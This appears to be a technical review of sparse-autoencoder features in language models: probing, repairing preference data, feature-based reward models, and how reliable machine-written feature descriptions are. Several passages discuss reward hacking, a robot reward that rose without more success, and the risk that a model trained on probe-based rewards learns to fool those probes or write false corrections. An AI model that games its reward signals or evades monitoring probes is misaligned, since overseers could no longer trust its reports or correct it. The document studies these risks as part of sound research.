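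People still have to check the AI system's judgments. How many they need to check depends on how precisely they want to know its error rate, and hardly at all on how many outputs it grades. If the true error rate is about 5%, checking a random sample of 200 labels will estimate it to within roughly 3 percentage points. At one minute each, this takes 200 minutes whether the system graded ten thousand outputs or ten million. Checking its judgments of 67 features by hand would take up to 134 minutes, so judging features and judging outputs require similar amounts of human time.

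When outputs can be graded with little human effort, judging features therefore saves less labor, at least where the grader is reliable. Such grading doesn't help when the labels lack the necessary information, as with the biographies of male professors and female nurses. A low error rate on outputs that people can check also doesn't guarantee good grades on those they can't.

### Do features reduce the number of labels needed?

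SAE features might save effort even if people don't judge them, by making each output label more useful. An ordinary probe on the imaginary model has to learn 2,000 weights, and with only 50 labeled examples, many sets of weights would fit. But if one SAE feature already corresponds to the concept, the labels only have to identify that feature. In the ideal case, each label would rule out half of the remaining features, so 16 labels would be enough to find the right one among 65,000. Using a few meaningful features should also make it harder for a probe to fit mistaken labels.

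*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary methods under difficult conditions, including few labels, incorrect labels, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, and test inputs unlike the training data. The SAE probes did not consistently do better.

The researchers had expected SAEs to help in these settings. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that early results repeatedly looked promising, but the advantage disappeared once they worked harder to find a strong baseline. They also used SAE features to find spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. They warn that an SAE's accuracy in reconstructing the model's states may be a poor guide to its practical value, so newer SAEs that are more accurate won't necessarily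 be more useful.

An SAE computes its activations from the model's internal state, so it cannot add information. It can only make some of the information easier to use, and it loses whatever ends up in the error term. If no feature matches the concept closely, or the closest one stays inactive on many relevant inputs, the probe has to combine several features, which reduces the number of labels saved.

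Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to AI safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that differed from the training examples. Features for general concepts should have an advantage on these unfamiliar requests, because a probe may have learned details of its training set. SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, which the team found effective and needed few resources. Partly because of these results, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

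These experiments mostly tested features as inputs to a probe, with labels determining how the probe used them. In SHIFT, a person supplies information that the labels don't contain, namely that gender should not affect the classification, so the results are not direct evidence against having people judge features. But they do make it harder to show that using features saves effort, because in the 134 minutes it takes to judge 67 features, a person could label 134 examples and train an ordinary probe. If suitable examples are available, the probe is the obvious method to try first.

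## Can feature judgments replace or repair preference labels?

Feature judgments can help repair preference labels, but so far they haven't replaced them. One judgment about one feature let Movva and colleagues correct up to 1,000 bad votes in a set of human comparisons. Other systems give features a larger role by building a reward model out of them or using an internal signal as the reward, but they still learn what to reward from output labels. Most of these systems either have an AI model judge the features or don't have them judged at all.

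### What the votes reward

Movva and colleagues train their SAEs on the difference between the text embeddings of the two replies in each pair. They learn only 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active on a typical pair. A person who spent two minutes on each feature could judge all 32 in about an hour. But because the features come from a separate embedding model, people can use the verdicts only to change the data, not to switch off features in a chatbot.

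To find out which features the labelers favored, the researchers fit a formula for each one:

P(first reply wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, which is positive if the first reply has more of it, and ℓ is the difference in length. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the vote after controlling for length, and α is a constant. Labelers often prefer longer replies, so without the length term a feature could seem to predict the vote only because it occurs in longer replies.

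The 32 features together predicted votes with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance. A reward model trained on the same votes reached 0.766. The features therefore miss about a third of what the reward model learned, and judging them cannot correct that part. The features do seem to match people's reasons for what they capture. In one dataset, some labelers explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active on the pair being judged, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

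Some effects are hard to judge. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered a reply's win rate by 34 points. Three-quarters of the labelers described themselves as politically center or left, so hostility to environmentalism was an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The votes were reasonable, so flipping the labels would be wrong, but a reward model trained on them might also penalize sustainability where it matters. Movva and colleagues suggest collecting replies that break the association between sustainability and losing.

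For some features, the right verdict differs from person to person. Most of the Community Alignment labelers preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers gave each labeler a personal weight for this feature, learned from up to 16 of that person's conversations. This raised the AUC on the person's other votes by up to 1.1 points. They left out political features to avoid telling people only what they already believed.

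### Flipping 1,000 votes

Movva and colleagues repaired preference labels from Chat Arena, where voters disliked refusals. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one reply typically turned down a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe reply. The researchers flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small Llama reward model on the modified data.

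They tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the best reply the highest score. On the safety questions, where random guessing is right 25% of the time, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The abstract reports this as a 37% gain, meaning 37 percentage points. Accuracy on the other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

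Judging 1,000 pairs by hand at a minute each would take about 17 hours, so judging one feature instead saved a lot of work. But 46.2% is still a poor score. A reward model that Zhang and colleagues built from a Llama model of similar size, using different preference data, scores 84.9% on the same questions. A developer who can get better data may have little reason to repair the Arena votes.

The SAE was probably more useful for finding the problem than for fixing it. Movva and colleagues also ran an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles that explain individual votes. None of the principles it produced for the Arena data suggested that voters preferred unsafe replies. But once someone knows to look for refusals, a language model can find them directly. In a separate check, one found explicit refusals in 8.8% of the Arena pairs.

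Flipping a label because of a feature also assumes that the voter was wrong on every selected pair. That seems reasonable for the pairs with the strongest activations, which the researchers examined. Pairs with weaker activations might include needless refusals that voters were right to reject.

### Discarding pairs that look unsafe

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, take features from inside a reward model and use them to clean its training data. They first trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons concerned with safety, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the reward model's internal states. They ranked the features by

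s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where h⁺ is a feature's total activation on preferred replies, h⁻ is its total on rejected ones, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. The constant keeps a feature that is hardly ever active from getting an extreme score.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating. People who rated 500 randomly chosen features gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

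GPT-4o decides only whether a feature concerns safety. The sign of s, which comes from the preference labels, determines whether the feature counts as safe or unsafe. For example, GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory themes, but the method counts it as safe because it was more active on preferred replies. Perhaps careful replies activate it because they discuss the harm they warn against.

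This reliance on the labels also limits what the method can repair. It scores each pair by how much safer the preferred reply looks than the rejected one, and discards the lowest-scoring pairs. It can therefore find labels that conflict with the rest of the dataset, but not a mistake that most labelers make. On the Arena votes, a refusal feature would be more active on rejected replies, so the method would treat refusing as unsafe and discard pairs in which voters preferred the refusal.

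The table shows results for the smaller of two reward models, which has about a billion parameters. Both scores come from the original RewardBench. The researchers either removed the 4% of pairs that looked worst or deliberately tried to do damage by flipping the labels on the 5% that looked best.

| How pairs were chosen | Safety, 4% removed | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
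| No change to the data | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 93.0 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's own scores | 92.8 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's scores | 92.6 | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| By the 32 features | 94.2 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Removing pairs chosen by their features raised the score by 1.9 points, but removing pairs at random raised it by 0.7. The 1.2-point difference is small, and the paper gives two different safety scores, 93.38 and 92.86, for the same model with 8% of its pairs removed. The flipping experiment is stronger evidence that the features identify the right pairs. Flipping 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered the safety score to 83.1 and left the chat score almost unchanged.

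Features seem to do better than GPT-4o-mini, which scored the pairs directly, but flipping the pairs GPT-4o-mini chose hurt chat performance much more than safety, so its scores apparently reflected general quality. A grader focused on safety would be a fairer comparison, and it wouldn't need an SAE.

The features also miss context that a labeler would notice. One user asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The labeler preferred a reply that gave writing advice to one that took "poison" literally and refused. This pair has a negative score, as if the labeler had chosen the less safe reply. Shi and colleagues suggest that removing too many pairs discards rare borderline cases like this one, which would explain why scores stopped improving after 4%.

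### A reward model made of features

Developers can also build the reward model itself from features. Zhang and colleagues' SARM computes its score as a weighted sum of SAE features. It learns the weights from about 80,000 preference pairs, without anyone judging the features. GPT-4o then describes the features so that a developer can change any weights that seem wrong.

This readability did not lower the model's benchmark score. SARM's largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion parameters. On the safety questions alone, SARM scored slightly lower than Skywork-Llama-8B, 91.3 compared with 94.2. Replacing the SAE with a randomly initialized layer of the same size reduced the overall score to 68.4, so the SAE's learned features did help.

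To test editing by hand, they chose the feature whose activity was most closely associated with safe replies and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose clearly for good replies to safety questions but barely moved for other replies, including bad replies to the same questions. Shi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they multiplied one safety feature's activation by five in their own reward model. The average score of preferred replies rose by 1.04 on 20 pairs about safety and by 0.02 on 20 pairs of general chat.

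These edits show that one number can change a reward in a fairly narrow set of cases, but not how a chatbot would behave after training on the edited reward. The chatbot might learn to produce whatever activates the feature. Zhang and colleagues also used output labels to choose the feature, comparing its activity on preferred and rejected replies from another safety dataset.

Training may also change what the features respond to. The researchers froze the SAE but kept training the language model layers that supply its input, so a feature that originally responded to insults could respond to something else by the end. GPT-4o described the features after this training, which avoids the problem for one finished model, but a developer could not safely reuse descriptions written before training.

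*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) uses SAE features to address reward hacking in the scoring of reasoning. Reward hacking occurs when a system gets high scores without doing the task well. The method identifies the confounding features behind it and adjusts for them.

### Naming the concepts first

A reward model can also have a concept bottleneck, in which people choose the concepts before training, so nobody has to work out afterwards what they mean. ArmoRM, which Zhang and colleagues use as a comparison, comes close to this design. It predicts separate ratings for named qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, then combines them into one score. The researchers object that having people rate replies on each concept costs more than having them choose the better reply, and gives labelers more to disagree about. ArmoRM scored 66.5 on RewardBench 2.

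A developer could cut labeling costs by requesting ratings only for the concepts and replies the model is least certain about. That would reduce the number of labels for each concept, but it would not help if people had left out an important concept. An SAE might find such a concept without anyone specifying it in advance, though someone would still have to identify it.

### Features that nobody reads

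*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses no human judgment of features. It counts how often each SAE feature is active on preferred and rejected replies, then keeps the 128 features most skewed toward each group. A small network learns to score replies from these 256 features, using about 1,000 labeled pairs per task. This training takes little compute because the language model doesn't change and the SAEs had already been published.

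The table shows how often, in percent, the resulting reward model preferred the right reply on two safety datasets and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All versions use the language model Gemma-2-9B.

| What the small network reads | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full internal state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| 256 selected feature directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
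| 256 random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

The selected directions did no better than the full internal state, and random directions came within three points of them, so finding meaningful features adds little to accuracy here. Most of the information these tasks require seems easy to read from the model in many ways.

Features may help more when the inputs differ from the training data. Liu and colleagues had a chatbot write pairs of replies, used each reward model to discard doubtful pairs, and trained the chatbot on the rest. The chatbot then favored the better reply on 79.9% of SafeRLHF test pairs when the reward model used the selected directions, compared with 78.7% when it used the full state and 78.1% with no reward model. The researchers attribute the difference to a mismatch between the chatbot's replies and the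 reward models' training pairs, which affected the full state more than the selected directions. On the other two datasets, the advantage over the full state was less than a percentage point.

The best version also loses one of the main advantages of judging features, which is that a feature affects only the inputs where it is active. This version measures how far the internal state points in each feature's direction, and that number is rarely zero even when the feature is inactive in the SAE. Changing how the network uses one direction could therefore affect almost every reply. The version that used actual activations kept the advantage but was less accurate.

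### Rewarding a model with its own internal signals

Internal signals can also serve as the reward itself. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, used them this way to train Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), aims to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact.

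RLFR uses four probes, and nobody judges individual features, despite the name. The first probe finds the words in an answer that make a checkable claim, and the second estimates how likely the claim is to be false. If that likelihood is high enough, the model has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct the claim. Of the other two probes, one scores retractions and the other scores corrections. In one answer, the model called Babe Ruth a 12-time World Series champion, then corrected the number to seven.

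During training, the reward is the probe's score multiplied by the original Gemma model's ratings for legibility and staying on topic. The ratings are included because the probes can't be expected to detect fluent nonsense. The researchers also steered the model being trained toward 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Otherwise it might have learned only to retract, which is easier because it doesn't require the right answer.

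The probes learned from a very large set of output labels. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers, and another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted roughly 5 million claims from them and checked each one twice using web search. It found support for 65.5% of the claims, judged 22.9% unsupported and left the rest undecided. Gemini then graded about 514,000 of Gemma's attempted corrections and a smaller number of retractions. Only 14.7% of the attempted corrections had fixed the error.

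At a minute per claim, a person would need more than 40 years of full-time work to check 5 million claims once. RLFR depends on cheap AI grading, so it doesn't help when neither people nor AI can label the outputs. People chose to reward the model for accuracy, but Gemini made nearly all the individual judgments.

### What the 58% includes

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but training alone reduced them by only 10%, which is the improvement a user would get from the trained model without any probes running. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, which seems to make the model more careful later in the same answer. The remaining 13 points came from corrections and retractions that dealt with individual false claims. The 58% reduction also involves generating 32 candidate responses to each suspicious claim and using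 the probes to choose one.

Much of the benefit doesn't require training on the reward. With the probes monitoring its output and its corrections inserted, the original Gemma model reduced hallucinations by about 31% in total. The trained system still has room to improve, since its probes caught 56% of the hallucinations and the model mishandled 42% of those.

The model did not reduce its errors simply by making fewer claims. After training, it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer without inserted corrections and 59.1 with them, compared with 63.6 before training. Scores on standard tests stayed about the same, although the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In rare cases, repeated corrections garbled the rest of an answer.

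Gemini supplied both the training labels and most of the final evaluation. If it regularly mistook some kind of false claim for a true one, the probes could learn the mistake and the evaluation would miss it. Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand for such problems, but the 58% still largely measures agreement with Gemini.

Some evidence suggests that the internal signal contains information the model does not readily put into words. The researchers generated 256 responses to each hallucination, then chose the best using either the probes or Gemma's written ratings from 1 to 10. The responses chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. But the probes had been trained on Gemini's grades, while Gemma had not. A conventional reward model trained on the same grades would be a closer comparison.

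### What the cost comparison includes

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064. The probes cost about $3,818, or one-ninetieth as much. Goodfire's web summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, gives a lower figure for the probes, roughly $2,500 for about 360 steps.

The comparison leaves out the cost of the labels that Gemini produced, using web searches, to train the probes. A developer has to pay for these labels before any training begins, so the saving is greatest when the same probes are used for a long training run, for several runs, or for monitoring afterwards. Someone who trained one model briefly might save much less than a factor of 90.

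A cheaper grader would also narrow the gap. The researchers propose using the probes for cases they classify with high confidence and a more expensive grader for the rest.

### A robot reward that rose without more success

In robotics, a feature-based reward was easy to raise but failed to improve behavior. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. The researchers found SAE features that seemed related to the task, to the stage the robot had reached and, in a small pilot, to whether it succeeded.

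They then generated several action sequences and chose those that scored highest on these features. The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, the same as when the researchers chose sequences at random or used random features. The unmodified Octo-Base succeeded in all four trials. With the researchers' sampling method but no reranking, it succeeded in three.

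Four trials are too few to say how much harm the reward did, but the result shows why a feature that accompanies success may be bad to maximize. A robot arm's features for "approaching the cup" might be active in most successful attempts, yet choosing actions to maximize that activity may not help the robot grasp the cup. RLFR had much better evidence for its reward because its probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded corrections and retractions. Its developers also checked whether higher rewards came with fewer false claims.

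### Does training on an internal signal spoil it?

Critics of using internal signals as rewards worry that a model may learn to score well on those signals without behaving better, which would also make the signals less useful for monitoring.

Goodfire replies that RLFR computes its rewards from a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text written by the model being trained, and the probes run on the copy's internal states. Training therefore can't raise the reward without changing the text, even if it changes how the trained model represents its claims. The company argues that in this case, learning to correct false claims was easier than learning to fool the probes.

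Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own internal states and used them to choose among 32 responses. The model successfully corrected or retracted essentially the same share of hallucinations as when the probes ran on the frozen copy. This suggests that the training had not made the reward probes less useful. The probes that detect false claims were never part of the reward, so their continued usefulness is weaker evidence of how training on a signal affects it.

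Using a frozen copy answers only part of the objection. A model could still learn to write false corrections that the copy's probes score as true, just as it can learn to exploit a conventional reward model. The legibility and topic ratings rule out some of these, but not false corrections that are clear and relevant. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might change the result. Their test covered one model, one kind of behavior and about 360 training steps. It compared the two sources of internal states using a single training run.

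## How reliable are descriptions of features?

Most descriptions fit the texts that activate a feature most strongly, but many are wrong or incomplete for other texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 machine-written descriptions that had scored very well on an automatic check. On average, a neuron stayed inactive on 36% of the text that fit its description, and half of the text that activated it did not fit the description.

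### How a description is written

A person usually describes a feature after reading the passages that activate it most. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 do this for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), the researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, or one in 12,000, along with the activations, and asked for a short description. Researchers later adopted this procedure for SAE features.

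A description can also be based on how the feature affects the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) multiplied a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final state into a score for every token, which gave a list of the words the feature promotes most. They also amplified the feature while the model processed random text, and recorded which words' scores changed most. GPT-4o mini then turned each list into a description. For the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate that these methods need about 140 and 390 times less computing than collecting activating texts.

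Lists of words can be ambiguous, though. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model has a single score for "bug", whether the word means an insect or a software fault. Some tools adjust an intermediate state so that it can be read as words, and the result can depend on the text researchers used to fit the adjustment. At one layer of a Ministral model, tools fitted on English text disagreed with tools fitted on Chinese text about the top word for every prompt.

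### Predicting activations from a description

To score its descriptions, OpenAI had a language model predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. This model, the simulator, reads a passage it has not seen before and guesses how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses â and the true activations a:

score = corr(a, â)

Suppose a feature has the description "female pronouns", and its activations on the words "the nurse said she left" are 0, 0, 0, 9 and 0. A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0 gets a perfect score of 1, because correlation ignores scale. If it also predicts 5 for "nurse", the score drops to 0.875. The actual test covered ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random.

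Simulating every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use two tests that need less, which *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) explains. In detection, a language model reads the description and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activated the feature. The results of both tests depend heavily on which passages are included.

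### A high score with low precision and recall

A description can do well on such a test and still be poor, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher has 100,000 passages and a feature described as "female pronouns". The 100 passages that activate the feature most strongly all contain a female pronoun. The counts for the whole collection are as follows.

| Passages | Feature active | Feature inactive |
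|---|---|---|
| With a female pronoun | 800 | 3,200 |
| Without one | 1,200 | 94,800 |

Huang and colleagues treat a description as a prediction of when the feature will be active. The description's precision is the share of matching passages that activate the feature, here 800 of 4,000, or 0.20. Its recall is the share of activating passages that match the description, here 800 of 2,000, or 0.40. The feature might actually respond to hospital vocabulary, and most strongly when the passage also mentions a woman.

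A test with the five strongest passages and five random ones would probably miss this. The five strongest all fit the description, and each random passage has a 4.4% chance of contradicting it, so about 80% of such tests would contain no contradiction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use the same two shares with the names exchanged, because they treat the feature as a detector of the concept. The F1 score is the same under either convention:

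F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example it is 0.27.

Huang and colleagues built a test for both kinds of error. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description. They took their 300 descriptions from the roughly 1,700 (the top 0.6%) that had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's test. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Descriptions assigned to random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real ones contained information. But among these top descriptions, a higher OpenAI score did not go with a higher F1 (correlation −0.1).

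The errors often involved obvious cases. A neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and another, described as responding to color words, was not active on "magenta". The ten-excerpt test rarely catches such gaps because any particular word is rare in random text.

When scoring a description, the choice of test passages matters more than the choice of formula. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* compared 17 scoring methods by how well they separated right descriptions from wrong ones in cases where the researchers already knew which were right. On GPT-2 small, correlation over all the inputs came first, at 0.99 out of 1. The same formula applied to only top-activating and random inputs came 15th, at 0.67. The two methods also ranked first and 15th on GPT-2 XL.

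### One neuron, several patterns

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can share a pattern that reflects the collection of texts more than the feature. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in BERT, an earlier Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten from each collection that most activated a given neuron.

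The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed across three collections of text. In questions from Quora, they were about what songs meant. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had seen only one collection could have written a confident description of the neuron that failed on the other two.

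Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The researchers also tested random directions in BERT's internal state, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of those sets.

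Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space of internal states, and sentences that are close together tend to be similar, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. A pattern in ten top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model has a feature for it, and the researchers recommend checking every description on several collections.

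Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers turned to SAEs. A description that names only one of these things will have low recall, and vague wording can hide the problem. Huang and colleagues note that more than 30% of the descriptions from OpenAI's project contain the phrase "related to". They ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. A scorer has to settle such questions, and a person who later relies on the description may settle them differently.

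### When a narrow feature takes over from a general one

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem specific to SAE features, called feature absorption. A general feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead.

Absorption results from the penalty that keeps an SAE's activations low. Suppose a model represents the word "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE could rebuild this state with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It could also learn a single feature that points halfway between the two directions, which needs an activation of only √2, about 1.41, to rebuild exactly the same state. The penalty favors the solution with the lower total activation, so the "starts with S" feature is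 active on "sand" and "sister" but not on "short".

Chanin and colleagues first showed this with artificial data built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when the researchers made one feature occur only alongside a more common one, the SAE's version of the common feature switched off whenever the rarer one was present.

The researchers then looked at SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One has a feature that identifies words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word. A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the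 first letter far more than switching off any other feature. That effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction.

Both features would probably receive misleading descriptions. "Starts with S" is too broad for the main feature, and "the word short" omits the spelling information that the other feature also carries. Reading top examples would not reveal either mistake, because the main feature's top examples all start with S and the other's all contain "short".

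Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active features. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it counts only those where one narrow feature completely replaces the broader one. Changing the number of active features did not solve the problem. With few active features, the first-letter features missed many of the right words, and increasing the number made them find more of those words but also activate on many wrong ones. No SAE's features performed as well as a probe trained on labeled words.

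First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is known for every word. If an SAE has a feature for deception, nobody has a complete list of deceptive texts to compare it with, so a deceptive text that the feature missed because of absorption would look like any other text on which the feature is inactive.

### What activates a feature and what it causes

A description can be right about when a feature is active and wrong about what the feature does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely. Only the two facts together suggest that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

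Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL by swapping activations between prompts. The model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If certain neurons represent the year, copying their activations from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their descriptions changed the output no more often than random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the concept in the test inputs changed it much more often, so the failure was partly in the descriptions. Even then, producing most of the effect took hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task where a single neuron was enough.

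Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of thousands of SAE features separately for activation and effect. In the activation test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if average activation was higher on the first five. In the effect test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to use the description to pick out the texts written with the described feature amplified. Guessing would be correct a third of the time.

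The table shows pass rates in percent for features from Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small, with margins of error of about two to three points.

| Basis of the description | Llama, activation | Llama, effect | GPT-2, activation | GPT-2, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| Promoted words | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| Words changed by amplifying | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
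| All three sources, one description | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| Three descriptions joined together | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

Activating texts gave much better descriptions of what activates a feature than promoted words did. Descriptions based on activating texts were not clearly worse at describing effects in these two models, but in one set of features from Gemma-2-2B they passed the effect test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those based on promoted words. Combining the sources usually helped, but the best method in the table still failed the activation test for more than a third of features and the effect test for nearly half.

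The activation test is also fairly lenient, because a description can pass even if it fits only a small part of what activates a feature. Ordinary neurons are active to some degree on nearly all text, so even a useless description of one would pass about half the time. This may help explain why descriptions of neurons in another Llama model, also based on activating texts, passed 85.6% of the time.

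The researchers then compared two descriptions for each of 100 Gemma features, one based on activating texts and one based on promoted words, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the promoted words suggested a broader concept. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. One such feature was active on mentions of notable places and organizations, while its promoted words suggested self-reflection and purpose. A person who saw only one of those descriptions could not tell that anything was missing.

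Some features have no activating texts to read. In some Gemma SAEs, up to 29% of features are "dead", meaning they were never active on the text used to describe features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts based on the words these features promote. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features tested from the model's main internal state and 9% of those tested from another part of each layer. Many of these features had been inactive only because the original text lacked the right input.

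### Good scores on untrained models

A score is easier to interpret if researchers know what it would be for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing.

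In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models than in larger ones. Fuzzing does measure something, because scores fell to about chance when the researchers replaced each token's usual embedding in the trained model with random noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

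This is probably because a random network still preserves much of the structure of its input. If "she" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, some direction in later layers will tend to respond to "she", even though the network has learned nothing about gender. An SAE can find that direction, and the description "the word she" will be accurate.

Heap and colleagues found support for this by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in trained models they responded to a wider variety in later layers, as more abstract features should. The fuzzing score did not reflect this difference. A high score is therefore evidence that a feature is active on what its description names, but not that the model learned the feature or uses it. The researchers recommend routine comparisons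 with random models, but do not conclude that SAEs fail to find real features.

### How far people agree

People mostly agree when the question is narrow. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied features that affect whether Gemma-3-4B responds as an assistant, plays a role or tells a story. They steered each feature, meaning they amplified or suppressed it, while the model wrote 72 short texts. Another language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, described the effect and marked the texts that showed it.

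To check these marks, an annotator labeled 191 texts from 25 features, and a second annotator labeled the same texts independently. They agreed on 93% of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement p_e that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. Danilov and colleagues report a kappa of 0.85, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement. The model's marks had an accuracy of 0.92 when measured against the first annotator's. It found 98% of the texts that showed the effect, and about 10% of the texts it marked did not show it.

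Both annotators saw the model's description of the effect alongside the steered text and an unsteered one, and judged only whether the steered text showed that effect. Their agreement does not establish that the description is complete, since the feature could have other effects that the description omits. It also does not show which inputs activate the feature in ordinary use.

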